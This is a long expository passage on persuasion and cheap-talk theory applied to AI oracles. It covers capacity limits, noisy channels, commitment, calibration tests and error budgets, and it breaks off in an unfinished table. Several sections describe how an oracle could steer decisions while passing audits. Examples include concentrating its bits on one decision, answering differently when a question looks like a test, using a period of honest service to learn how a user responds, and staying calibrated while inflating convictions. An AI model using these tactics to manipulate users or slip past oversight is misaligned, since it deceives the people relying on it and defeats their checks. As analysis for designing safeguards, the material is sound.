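Linking can matter much more when each decision is complicated. With one yes-or-no answer per machine, the technician from the previous section could get a part replaced on 37.5% of visits. Now suppose the owner has a long row of broken machines, each with one failed part, and reads all the technician's answers before she replaces anything. Naming a part with 80% accuracy takes 1.15 bits per machine, and each yes-or-no answer still carries at most one bit. The technician can therefore name parts this accurately for at least 87% of the machines, saying nothing useful about the rest, and more than double the replacement rate.

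A designer who restricts an oracle to yes or no and then asks it a thousand questions may face the same problem. The relevant limit is the total number of bits across all the answers, because an answer nominally about machine 12 can carry part of a message about machine 40. Rules against combining answers from several oracles address a related danger. However, linking answers across questions gains the advisor nothing if every question has its own noiseless yes-or-no answer and every decision has only two options, because the advisor can then reach its unrestricted payoff one question at a time.

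The theorem also limits only the average across decisions. An oracle that aims to steer only one of the thousand decisions can use all its answers on that one. It then has ten bits for that decision, far more than it needs, even though the average capacity is only a hundredth of a bit per decision.

### Noisy answers

Suppose the channel flips each binary message a quarter of the time. With one project and one message, the firm gets no approvals, because even if it reports honestly, a "good" message leaves the investors only 3/4 sure that the project is good. But with many projects and one noisy message for each, the approval rate approaches 0.298, about 52% of what the firm gets with unrestricted communication. A designer who tested the noise on one question at a time would wrongly conclude that it removed all of the firm's influence.

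Over long sequences, only the channel's capacity matters. This channel carries about 0.19 bits per use. A channel that flips 11% of its messages carries half a bit per use, so it limits the firm as much as a noiseless one-bit channel that the firm can use only once for every two projects.

An advisor that can commit never gains from more noise, because it could have added the same noise itself. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) cites earlier work showing that, for a single decision, a noisier symmetric channel lowers the advisor's payoff. Le Treust and Tomala note that without commitment, noise can improve communication.

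An advisor with a limited list of answers never needs more answers than there are states, but one with limited channel capacity may need to produce one more belief than there are states. Suppose the investors can choose between two risky projects, exactly one of which will pay off, and the firm is happy with either. Without noise, the firm reveals the truth and always gets an investment. When the channel flips a quarter of the messages, rules that produce two different beliefs get an investment in at most 29.8% of decisions over a long sequence, while the best rule produces three beliefs and gets one in 41.3%. The best rule leaves the investors at even odds most of the time, which uses no capacity, and uses all the capacity to make them 7/8 sure of one project or the other in the remaining cases.

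### A price on each bit

The same limit has a second description. Imagine that the advisor can convey as much as it likes but pays a price t for each bit beyond its allowance c, and gets the same price back for each bit it leaves unused. Then

$$V(\mu_0,c)=\min_{t\ge 0}\ \Big\{\operatorname{cav}\big(\hat v+tH\big)(\mu_0)-t\,\big(H(\mu_0)-c\big)\Big\},$$

where "cav" stands for concavification, the construction used for the prosecutor. At the right price, the advisor has no reason to go over its allowance, and its payoff equals the one under the limit. That price is also the value of a little more capacity.

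For the firm, the first bits are worth about 2.2 approvals each. At half a bit per project, another bit is worth about 0.4 approvals, and above 0.69 bits per project it is worth nothing. The value of an extra bit never rises as capacity grows, because an advisor with many decisions can use a richer rule for some and a poorer one for the rest. This is not guaranteed for a single decision with a fixed list, where only the bound on the value of one extra answer applies.

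*Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) puts a price on information instead of limiting it. The prosecutor pays in proportion to how much his investigation would reduce the uncertainty of someone who began at even odds. When investigating is free, he gets 60% of defendants convicted. At a price of 2 per unit of entropy, measured with natural logarithms, he gets 43% convicted, because conclusive proof of innocence is too expensive. At a price of 10, he doesn't investigate and gets no convictions.

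A higher price on communication never leads the user to act more in the advisor's favor on average, but it does not necessarily help the user. The judge is equally well off at every price, and a user whose interests match the advisor's can only lose from a higher one. But Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which a small price leads the advisor to reveal something it would otherwise have hidden, and the user gains.

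### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes independent facts, and the cap can fail badly without them. Suppose that ten projects are either all good or all bad because they depend on the same technology. A single yes-or-no answer can then get all ten approved 4/7 of the time (about 57%), although the formula for a tenth of a bit per project would give 18%. Decisions that depend on the same fact are effectively one large decision. Le Treust and Tomala leave the best payoff for correlated facts as an open problem, but they extend the theorem to decisions of several known types, each repeated many times. The capacity then limits the average information across all the types, and the advisor can use more bits on the decisions where they raise the payoff most.

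The user must also wait for the whole sequence before she acts. If the advisor learns each fact only when the question comes up and the user acts at once, each answer can influence only the current decision. With one noiseless answer per question, the advisor then cannot exceed the limit for a single decision, so the technician is back to 37.5%. Acting at once gives much less protection if the advisor knows the facts in advance, because the advisor can use early answers to describe later cases.

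Other models include time from the start. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) shows how to calculate the best rule when the rate of information is capped and the user may act before all of it arrives. In *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion* (2025), an advisor divides a fixed sampling budget among several changing sources. To influence the user about any one source, the advisor must sample it at some minimum rate, so it can't spread its samples as thinly as the firm spreads its bits.

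The user often has her own information. *Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) proves a version of the bound for this case, where the capacity limits only what the answers add to what she already knows. Her information can hurt the advisor by leading her to an action the advisor dislikes, but it can also help by widening the range of beliefs the advisor can produce.

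Linking decisions does not always help. Le Treust and Tomala cite a result that when facts and noise are normally distributed and losses are quadratic, the best rule for one decision is also the best for many. Akyol (2026) studies normally distributed facts with a limit on bits instead, in *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design*. For a single quantity, R bits per decision can reduce the variance of the user's error to 1/4^R of its original value at best, so one bit can remove at most three quarters of it.

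Asking many questions can partly make up for an advisor's inability to commit. In Jain (2026), *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, the user gives each message a quota. Once the advisor has used up the quota for "good", she treats any further "good" as a different message. The advisor can still change which cases it calls good, but not how many. An advisor like the firm has no reason to change them, because it gains the same from an approval whether or not the project is good. Over a long run, it gets as much as it would with commitment. Jain assumes enough messages for each decision, so the result does not show how the capacity bound changes without commitment. The result also requires the user to follow the quota even when another action looks better at that moment. In the model of Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), she cannot do this, and an advisor like the firm gains nothing from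 repetition.

The quota idea appeared earlier in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007), where people must budget their reports so that the frequencies match the known distribution of preferences. The loss from having to induce honest reports becomes negligible as the number of linked decisions grows. A 2022 comment by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel corrected one bound in the paper and confirmed that the share of lies still approaches zero.

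A user has another defense if she can publicly commit to how she will interpret every message before the advisor chooses what to send. *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (2023) shows that, even on a noiseless channel, she does best to recover only some of the possible sequences of facts and deliberately get the others wrong. Trying to recover more would give the advisor more ways to lie, so she leaves part of the channel unused.

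## When the answering rule is not fixed, or the user does not know it

Most of the bounds so far assume that the advisor has committed to an answering rule that the user knows. Without commitment, the advisor usually has less influence. But if the user is wrong about the rule, the advisor may completely control her decision with a single number.

### Cheap talk

Economists call it cheap talk when answers have no direct effect on payoffs, the user cannot verify them, and the advisor chooses each one freely after seeing the facts. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

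Suppose a town must decide what share of a repair fund to spend on a bridge. The right share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An engineer knows the right share but always wants the town to spend b more. The town and the engineer each have a loss equal to the square of the difference between the share spent and the share they each want.

If the town took every figure at face value, the engineer would add b. If the town then subtracted b, he would add 2b. The solution is therefore an equilibrium, in which the engineer's answers are best for him given how the town reads them, and the town reads them correctly given how he answers. There is always an equilibrium in which his answers carry no information and the town ignores them.

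Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the engineer in effect says only which of a limited number of intervals contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course why the number of intervals is limited. For any two amounts that the town might spend after different answers, there is a true value at which the engineer is indifferent between them. At that value, both the right share and the engineer's preferred share lie between the two amounts. Since these shares differ by b, the amounts must be at least b apart, so only a limited number of them can fit between 0 and 1.

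The same indifference determines the intervals exactly. The town spends the midpoint of whichever interval the engineer reports. Let t be the point where an interval of length ℓ meets the next one up, of length ℓ′. At t, the engineer would like t + b, and he is indifferent only if this lies halfway between the two midpoints:

$$b+\tfrac{\ell}{2}=\tfrac{\ell'}{2}-b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell'=\ell+4b .$$

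Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to

$$N\ell_1+4b\,(1+2+\dots+(N-1))=N\ell_1+2N(N-1)b=1 .$$

The first interval must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three. Their lengths are about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut points are near 0.133 and 0.467, and the town spends about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, depending on the answer. Allowing more than three answers adds nothing. The three answers carry about 1.4 bits on average, so a list of 1,024 answers would leave most of its ten bits unused. The maximum is seven intervals at b = 0.01, two at b = 0.12, and one from b = 0.25 upwards, where the engineer can tell the town nothing.

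Fewer intervals are also possible, but economists usually assume that the two sides settle on the maximum. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) supports this assumption for cases like this one. If both sides treat higher answers as meaning higher values and repeatedly adjust to each other, they converge on the equilibrium with the most intervals. An advisor with an upward bias then uses only the highest answers, so on a ten-point scale this engineer would only say 8, 9 or 10.

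The town's average spending stays at 0.5 despite his bias, because the town allows for the exaggeration. The bias only makes his answers less informative. They remove about 81% of the town's uncertainty, measured as variance, while exact answers would remove all of it. If he could commit to a rule, he would choose to report the exact figure, because his average loss is the town's average loss plus b². His inability to commit therefore hurts both of them. Limiting him to two answers would make things worse, since they remove only 72% of the variance.

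The engineer can exaggerate because he can overstate the right share by a small amount. If the right share could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, an engineer who wanted 0.05 more would tell the truth, because claiming the next step up would overshoot his own target by 0.20. Wolitzky notes that this truthful equilibrium breaks down as the steps get finer. The right share itself has to come in steps. If it is continuous, giving the engineer four possible answers still produces at most three intervals.

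### An advisor that wants the same thing whatever the facts

The town can learn something from the engineer because he wants more spending on a bridge that needs more. The prosecutor, by contrast, wants a conviction whatever the facts. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies advisors like the prosecutor, such as salespeople on commission. If one answer served such an advisor better than another, he would always give the better one, so in equilibrium every answer he uses must be worth the same to him.

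If the prosecutor cannot commit to an answering rule, he gets no convictions. Every answer he uses must lead to a conviction equally often. If any of them ever did, the judge would have to put the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more after every answer. But these probabilities must average to the prior of 0.3, so at least one of them is 0.3 or lower. This holds however many answers he may give. The judge therefore acquits everyone and decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same as when he could commit.

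An advisor who can bring about several actions may do better. In an example from Lipnowski and Ravid, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if he is at least 3/4 sure it is good. The think tank gets 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. If he believed its recommendations, it would always recommend the second.

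The think tank can fix this by making its recommendation of the second reform less reliable. It recommends the second reform whenever that one is good, and also a third of the time when the first is good. The recommendation is then right 3/4 of the time, so the lawmaker is indifferent about following it, and he passes the second reform half the time it is recommended. Recommending the second reform is therefore worth half of 2, or 1, the same as recommending the first, so the think tank has no reason to lie. It earns 1 on average, compared with 5/3 under commitment, when the lawmaker would follow every recommendation.

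In general, such an advisor can reach a payoff above what silence gives if and only if, under some answering rule, even its worst answer is worth at least that much. Aybas and Turkel extend the result to a list of k answers in an appendix. In the notation used for V(k), the advisor's best payoff without commitment is

$$V_{\text{talk}}(k)=\max_{\tau}\ \min_{i:\,\tau_i>0}\ \hat v(\mu_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i\,\mu_i=\mu_0 .$$

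The only change from V(k) is that the minimum replaces the average. This makes a large difference for the technician who earns a fee for replacing any of five parts.

| Answers allowed | Replacements with commitment | Replacements without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 0% |
| 4 or 5 | 100% | 100% |

With two or three answers, at least one must fail to persuade the owner. The technician would never give that answer, so the owner cannot trust the others. With four answers, every one persuades her, so he has no reason to prefer one over another. A limit of three answers therefore removes all his influence if he cannot commit to an answering rule, but less than half of it if he can.

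An advisor with several things to sell can also make believable comparisons between them. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to a buyer whose alternative is also worth a random amount. Because the seller earns the same from either product, he can credibly say which is better, though not that both are excellent. This one-bit answer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits the buyer.

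These equilibria may be fragile. The technician names the right part only because he doesn't care which part he replaces. If he had slight preferences that changed daily and were hidden from the owner, his answers might follow those instead of the facts. Wolitzky raises this doubt about the whole class of models and treats it as an open question.

### Rules that hold only part of the time

An advisor may be only partly committed, following the announced rule in some cases and answering as he likes in others. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies an advisor who commissions a report and can influence its contents with some probability. It shows that raising this probability can help the user and can make the advisor's payoff drop suddenly.

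Suppose the prosecutor can override the official report in a random fifth of cases, and the judge knows this but cannot tell which cases they are. The prosecutor makes every overridden report "guilty", which covers a fifth of the innocent defendants. In the remaining cases, suppose the official rule gives a "guilty" report for about 2/7 of the innocent defendants instead of 3/7. The total share of innocent defendants reported guilty is then still 3/7, and the judge still convicts 60% of all defendants.

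A more honest official rule can make up for overrides and keep convictions at 60% until overrides reach 3/7 of cases, when the official rule must be completely honest. Beyond that, most of the defendants reported as guilty are innocent, and convictions fall to zero with no earlier decline as a warning.

In most problems with finitely many facts and actions, a very small doubt about the advisor's commitment barely lowers the advisor's payoff. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) proves this for problems where every action that is best for the user at some belief is the only best action at some belief. Its counterexample is a judge who considers two sentences equally just, while the prosecutor prefers acquittal to one of them. Whether the prosecutor gains from providing information then depends on which of the two sentences the judge chooses.

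Sometimes the user can see only how often the advisor gives each answer. The advisor could then secretly change the rule, as long as these frequencies stay the same. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies which rules the advisor would have no reason to change in this way. The prosecutor can still get 60% of defendants convicted, because he gains nothing by changing which defendants get which answer.

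Lin and Liu give an example with the same numbers in which a used-car dealer replaces the prosecutor and good cars replace guilty defendants. The best rule under commitment passes 60% of the cars, including all the good ones. But only the good cars are worth anything to the dealer unsold, so he would rather fail all of them and pass 60 bad cars out of every 100 cars, which keeps the pass rate at 60%. Buyers foresee this and buy nothing. An auditor who checks only how often an oracle says "yes" faces the same problem if the oracle cares which cases get that answer.

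Other arrangements can restore the advisor's full influence. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the advisor runs a number of tests that the user cannot observe and may withhold results. The advisor still does as well as it would with commitment if it can always run at least one test and the user has a response that the advisor likes no better than any action it was aiming for, such as acquittal in the prosecutor's case. *Persuasion for the long run* shows that a public record of past accuracy can also replace commitment and leave the advisor just as well off, if the record contains only coarse summary statistics.

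### A user with a fixed response

In all these models, the user understands how the advisor behaves. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) begins with a user who doesn't. An algorithm recommends a number n between 0 and 1, and a person turns it into a decision by a fixed rule g(n, x′), where x′ is the part of the case file that the person uses. By choosing this one number, the algorithm can bring about any decision within the range of the person's responses for that case, but no other.

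In Xu and Dean's example, a loan manager is too cautious about high probabilities. When the algorithm reports a chance of repayment n, he acts as if the chance were

$$w(n)=\frac{n^{0.5}}{n^{0.5}+(1-n)^{0.5}} .$$

This means he takes the square root of the reported odds. If the algorithm reports a true chance of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, he acts as if the odds were 2 to 1, a chance of about 0.67. To get him to act on 0.8, the algorithm has to report odds of 16 to 1, a chance of about 0.94.

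Here the false report corrects a mistake, and Xu and Dean present such corrections as a possible benefit. But the same method works for any target. An algorithm designed to make the manager treat this applicant as a 30% prospect would report about 0.16. Bayes plausibility does not prevent this, because the manager never checks how often the algorithm reports 0.16 or what usually follows.

A shorter list of answers narrows how the user can respond. If the algorithm could report only 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, the manager would never act on a number below 0.25 or above 0.75. But if he approves every loan he rates above 0.7, the algorithm can still decide every application by reporting 0.9 to approve a loan and any lower number to reject it. If a user always follows a yes-or-no answer, the advisor completely controls a yes-or-no decision.

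The algorithm also needs information about how the person responds, and Xu and Dean show that it can learn this from past cases even if all its recommendations in them were honest. They assume that only a few numbers in the response's general form are unknown. For responses like the loan manager's, the algorithm mainly needs two past cases that looked the same to him but received different recommendations. Honest recommendations vary this way because the algorithm has access to more of the file than he does.

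Suppose two applicants look identical to the manager. The algorithm truthfully reports 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other, and he acts as if the chances were 0.5 and 0.67. Quadrupling the reported odds has doubled the odds he acts on, which reveals that he acts on the square root of the reported odds. The algorithm can now calculate what to report about any similar applicant to get its target decision.

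A period of honest service can therefore give the algorithm data it can later use to steer the manager. However, Xu and Dean's result is a best case for the algorithm, because it assumes that the manager responds without randomness and has no information of his own. Later sections cover how people actually respond to short answers.

### When the user catches on

Xu and Dean then let the person and the algorithm take turns adjusting. Suppose the manager wants to be more lenient, so he doubles the odds he believes. To make his decisions match the true odds, the algorithm halves the odds it reports. The manager works this out and multiplies the reported odds by four, doubling once to undo the halving and again to be lenient. The algorithm then reports a quarter of the true odds, and so on.

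Each side can undo the other's last adjustment, so no information is lost at first, but the reports keep falling. For an applicant with an even chance of repaying, the algorithm's first five adjusted reports are about 33%, 20%, 11%, 6% and 3%. If reports must be whole percentages, applicants with different chances of repaying soon get the same number. In the limit, the algorithm reports 0 for everyone except those certain to repay.

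If the two sides instead choose their rules at the same time, the outcome is Crawford and Sobel's. Wherever the manager's and the algorithm's objectives clearly favor different decisions, the algorithm can reveal only which interval contains the truth. The closer their objectives, the more intervals there can be, and if their objectives are far enough apart, the reports give him no information. So the same algorithm could fully control a manager who never questions it, but might have no influence on one who understands its objective.

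### Which model fits an AI oracle

A deployed model with fixed weights has a fixed answering rule. Given the same input and settings, it produces the same answer, or the same distribution of answers, every time. Testers can ask it thousands of questions whose answers they already know to estimate how often it says "yes" when the truth is "no". Few human advisors would agree to such testing. On this view, the oracle resembles a committed advisor even without a promise to follow the rule.

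*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheap talk is the better model because a language model answers after it has seen the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a rule that outsiders have verified. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuading model explains its answering rule as part of the conversation, but that explanation is also an unverified answer unless the user can check it.

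The experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into either theoretical model. They gave language models the engineer's problem, and under ordinary instructions the language models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. This can't be a cheap-talk equilibrium, because a user who knew the rule could subtract the bias and recover the exact value. The language models behaved as if they had a stable rule, but that rule didn't serve the aim they had been given.

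Testing can replace commitment only if the rule stays the same between testing and use. The oracle might answer a question differently if the wording or setting suggests a test. It might also depart from its usual rule so rarely that testers miss it. If it did so in one case in 10,000, a thousand random tests would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case. A developer who retrains the oracle on users' reactions changes the rule with every release, much as the algorithm does when it takes turns with the manager.

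In the last two rows below, an oracle takes the prosecutor's place. Testing has convinced the judge that it is honest, and she acts on its answers.

| What the judge believes | What the oracle does | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule, which is fixed | Follows the prosecutor's best rule | 60% | 70% |
| The oracle may say whatever suits it | Says whatever suits it | 0% | 70% |
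| The oracle is honest | Says "guilty" regardless of the facts in 10% of cases, and is honest in the rest | 37% | 93% |
| The oracle is honest | Always says "guilty" | 100% | 30% |

In the first two rows, an informed user is guaranteed to do at least as well as they would by ignoring the advisor. This guarantee requires only that the user correctly understands how the advisor answers, so the advisor doesn't need to commit to an answering rule. The limit on the advisor's payoff, V(k), also holds in both rows.

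But a reliable test does not necessarily reduce steering. If the judge learned through testing that the oracle would always follow the prosecutor's best rule, convictions would rise from zero to 60%.

In the last two rows, the judge is wrong about the rule, and neither guarantee applies. How much she can lose depends on how far the actual rule differs from the one she believes in. Suppose she trusts an oracle that answers honestly in some cases and says "guilty" in the rest, whatever the truth. She does at least as well with it as without it if those other cases make up no more than 3/7 of the total. Above 3/7 she does worse, because most of the people it calls guilty are innocent.

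She has this margin only because the tested rule was honest. If testing had instead shown the prosecutor's best rule, following the oracle would leave her no better off than ignoring it, and any extra "guilty" answers about innocent people would leave her worse off.

When the user is wrong about the rule, the only remaining limit on the oracle is how she responds to its answers. It can bring about only actions that some answer on the list would lead her to take. If the judge treated "guilty" as a reason to order a second investigation and never convicted on the oracle's word alone, the oracle's answer could not lead directly to a conviction under any answering rule, tested or untested.

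## Probability answers that must pass a calibration test

A user who does not know the advisor's answering rule can still check the advisor's record. If the advisor states probabilities and she later learns what happened, she can see whether the event occurred in about 70% of the cases in which it said 70%. An advisor is calibrated if every probability it states matches the frequency of the event in the cases where it stated that probability.

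This check would have protected the judge who trusted an oracle that always said "guilty". If the oracle had stated guilt with 100% certainty, she would have found that only 30% of those defendants were guilty, and she would have stopped trusting it.

But the prosecutor can pass the test and still steer the judge. He says the probability of guilt is 50% in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty. He says 0% in the remaining cases, where all the defendants are innocent. Both numbers match the actual share of guilty defendants, and the judge still convicts 60% of all defendants.

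No calibrated advisor can get this judge to convict in more than 60% of cases. This limit holds even if she doesn't know the prosecutor's rule, because the record of outcomes now ensures Bayes plausibility.

### The repeated test

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an advisor who makes forecasts in a long series of cases. Let N_T[f] be the number of times the advisor has stated probability f in the first T cases, and let q_T[f] be the share of those cases in which the event occurred. For a yes-or-no event, the advisor passes if

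$$\sum_{f}\frac{N_T[f]}{T}\,\bigl|\,q_T[f]-f\,\bigr|\ \le\ \varepsilon_T ,$$

up to a constant factor in how they measure distance. The permitted error ε_T shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, slowly enough that an honest advisor rarely fails.

The test rules out exaggerated forecasts but allows vague ones. In one example, each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. An honest forecaster says 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day, and passes. In a ten-day sample, a vaguer forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% also passes, because it rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and two of the five with a 40% forecast. A forecaster who says 100% after rain and 0% after a dry day fails.

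While the advisor passes the calibration test, the user treats each forecast as the true probability and chooses her best action. When it fails, she ignores the forecast and the advisor incurs a penalty. The advisor knows the true probability in each case, though not necessarily the outcome. Jain and Perchet also assume that forecasts do not alter the events they describe and that the user always learns the outcome. The second assumption can fail in practice. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

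The main theorem reduces this repeated game to a single persuasion problem. Let P be the long-run distribution of the true probabilities and Q the distribution of the stated ones. The advisor's best average payoff is

$$\max_{Q}\ \sum_f Q(f)\,\hat v(f)\quad\text{subject to } Q \text{ being a mean-preserving contraction of } P .$$

Merging cases with different true probabilities and stating their average produces a mean-preserving contraction. The advisor can merge cases in any proportions, but it cannot make the stated probabilities more spread out than the true ones. If the advisor always knows the outcome, as the prosecutor does, the formula gives the same V as before.

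An advisor with less information has less power to steer decisions. Suppose that, in the same climate, where rainy and dry days are equally common, a company sells daily rain insurance to a customer who buys whenever the forecast is at least 60%. The company knows only that the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half, so if it forecasts honestly, it sells insurance on half of all days. If it instead says 60% on every 80% day and on half of the 20% days, it sells insurance on 75% of days and remains perfectly calibrated. If it knew the next day's weather for certain, it could sell insurance on 83% of days.

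Failing the test occasionally could benefit the advisor if it left a more favorable mix of cases for the times when the user trusts it. Jain and Perchet prove that this gain is at most proportional to how often the advisor fails, so a large enough penalty makes failing unprofitable. They conclude that calibration can replace commitment. For a user worried about steering, the test also has a drawback, because under it the prosecutor can regain the convictions he lost when he was free to say anything.

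An advisor can pass the test without knowing anything. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration for any sequence of events by choosing forecasts partly at random. Jain and Perchet calculate what an advisor with no knowledge can guarantee itself this way. If the events follow a stable random process, it can do about as well as if it stated the base rate every time. Stating the base rate gets every defendant convicted when 60% are guilty, but guarantees no convictions when 30% are. If an adversary chooses the events, the guarantee at a 60% base rate falls to about 20% convictions. The adversary could make everyone guilty in a fifth of the cases and just under half guilty in the rest, and a forecaster that tracked these changes would get convictions only in that fifth.

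### Learning from past payoffs instead

A user might skip the calibration test and learn from experience instead. After each forecast, she chooses the action that would have given her the best total result on past occasions with the same forecast. Many standard learning algorithms behave roughly like this. Jain and Perchet prove that an informed advisor can always do at least as well against such a user as against one who applies the test, and sometimes better.

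In the paper's example, the chance of rain is either 20% or 80%, equally often. The user has four actions, each best for one quarter of the probability scale. The advisor earns 2 from either outer action. From the action for 25–50%, the advisor earns 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. From the action for 50–75%, the advisor earns 4 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. Under the calibration test, the advisor can average at most 2.

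Against the learner, the advisor uses the labels "low" and "high" honestly for the first half of the period and then swaps them. The user's averages lag behind the swap. Early in the second half, the share of rainy days in her record for "low" rises above 25%, and she switches to the action for 25–50%. But the chance of rain on days labeled "low" is now 80%, so the advisor earns 3.2 from each on average. The same happens in reverse with "high". Over the whole period, the advisor averages about 2.55. The user averages 5.0, which she could have earned by ignoring the labels, compared with 6.4 under honest forecasts.

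A calibration test would detect the swap. "Low" would have to stand for a fixed probability of rain, such as 20%, but the share of "low" days on which it rained would rise towards 50%.

### Spending an error budget

Any real test must tolerate some error, because even an honest advisor's probabilities will differ from the observed frequencies by chance. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) lets the advisor use this tolerance deliberately. Its main measure of error is the average distance between the stated probability and the true frequency of the event when that probability is stated. The user trusts any advisor whose error is at most ε.

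Their solution for two actions shows what the budget is worth to the prosecutor. Suppose he says 50% about a share x of defendants, including all the guilty ones, and 0% about the rest. The 50% forecasts promise that 0.5x of all defendants are guilty, but only 0.3 are. The error is therefore 0.5x − 0.3, and setting it equal to ε gives

$$x=0.6+2\varepsilon .$$

Each percentage point of permitted error raises the conviction rate by two percentage points. With a permitted error of 0.05, the advisor gets 70% of defendants convicted, and the judge is right in only 60% of cases, compared with 70% if she ignored him. With a permitted error of 0.2, he says 50% about everyone, and she convicts them all. In this example, any permitted error leaves her worse off than ignoring him. For a user who acts at threshold T, the share of cases in which the user acts is (prior + ε)/T, up to 100%, so each point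 of error raises that share less when the user requires more certainty.

Feng and Tang prove that when the advisor cares only about the user's action, it can confine its false forecasts to the ends of the range, overstating the highest probabilities, understating the lowest, or both, while forecasting accurately in between. Because the problem is a linear program, each extra unit of budget is worth no more to the advisor than the last. Feng and Tang point out that neural networks often show the same pattern of errors. Ordinary image classifiers also make overconfident predictions, so an auditor who finds this pattern cannot infer from it that a model is steering anyone.

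A larger budget can help the user. Feng and Tang construct a case in which she does better when the advisor is allowed some error than when it must be perfectly calibrated.

A smaller tolerance takes more data to enforce. In 100 cases, the prosecutor with a budget of 0.05 says 50% about 70 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty instead of the expected 35. If each of the 70 had an even chance of being guilty, 30 or fewer would be guilty about one time in seven. In 1,000 cases, 300 of 700 would be guilty instead of the expected 350, a shortfall that would almost never happen by chance.

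The calibration test's error tolerance is also an average, so a rare lie uses up little of it. A tolerance of 0.01 over 1,000 questions allows ten answers of 100% about events that then don't happen. An advisor that cared about only those ten decisions could control all of them and still pass.

### Testing only the errors that affect decisions

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, use a weaker test. They group cases by the action that the forecast leads the user to take and check the average error in each group. If Y is the outcome, f the forecast and a*(f) the user's best action given f, the test requires

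$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f)\cdot \mathbf 1\{a^*(f)=a\}\bigr]\Bigr|\ \le\ \varepsilon\qquad\text{for every action } a .$$

Suppose an advisor says 50% about 100 defendants, of whom 40 are guilty, and 80% about another 100, of whom 90 are guilty. The judge convicts all 200, so the test treats them as one group. The forecasts average 65%, and 65% of the defendants are guilty, so the advisor passes even though both forecasts are wrong. If the judge convicted only at 70% or above, the second hundred would be a separate group with an error of ten percentage points, and the advisor would fail. Running the test therefore requires knowing what each user wants.

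In return, it limits the regret of the users it covers. Tang and colleagues prove that a user who follows the forecasts could not have gained more than 2L|A|ε on average by systematically swapping actions, for instance by acquitting whenever the forecast led her to convict. Here |A| is the number of actions and L is the most her payoff can change per unit change in the outcome. For the judge, the bound is 4ε. When the prosecutor uses a budget of ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.2 and the judge's actual regret is 0.1, because she is right 60% of the time when she could have been right 70% of the time.

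If there is only one user and the advisor must pass exactly, the weaker test gives the advisor no extra influence. Replacing every forecast in a group with the group's true average makes the advisor fully calibrated without changing the user's actions.

The advisor can exploit the test without knowing the true probabilities by using an algorithm from Tang and colleagues that learns from past cases. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts a predictor to produce the actions the advisor wants, while an automated auditor raises the penalty on whichever group has the largest error. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate predictors and doesn't depend on the number of possible case files. With one user, the advisor does nearly as well as if it had known the true distribution and chosen from the same predictors.

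An advisor can have a lot of influence over a user even when her regret is low. In another of their examples, the outcome is always a coin flip, and the user switches actions when the stated probability crosses 50%. By always saying slightly more or slightly less than 50%, an advisor can make her take either action every time, with an error as small as it likes. She loses nothing, because both actions are equally good for her, but the probability that she takes the advisor's preferred action goes from 0% to 100%.

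### False forecasts and uninformative ones

A forecast can fail a user by being false or by leaving out what the advisor knows. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate the two with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t}(f_t-\omega_t)^2}_{\text{Brier score}}=\underbrace{\sum_f\frac{N_T[f]}{T}\,(q_T[f]-f)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_f\frac{N_T[f]}{T}\,q_T[f]\,(1-q_T[f])}_{\text{refinement}} .$$

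The calibration part measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The refinement part measures how much outcomes vary among cases with the same forecast, and it is zero only if all cases with the same forecast have the same outcome.

| What the prosecutor states | Calibration | Refinement | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
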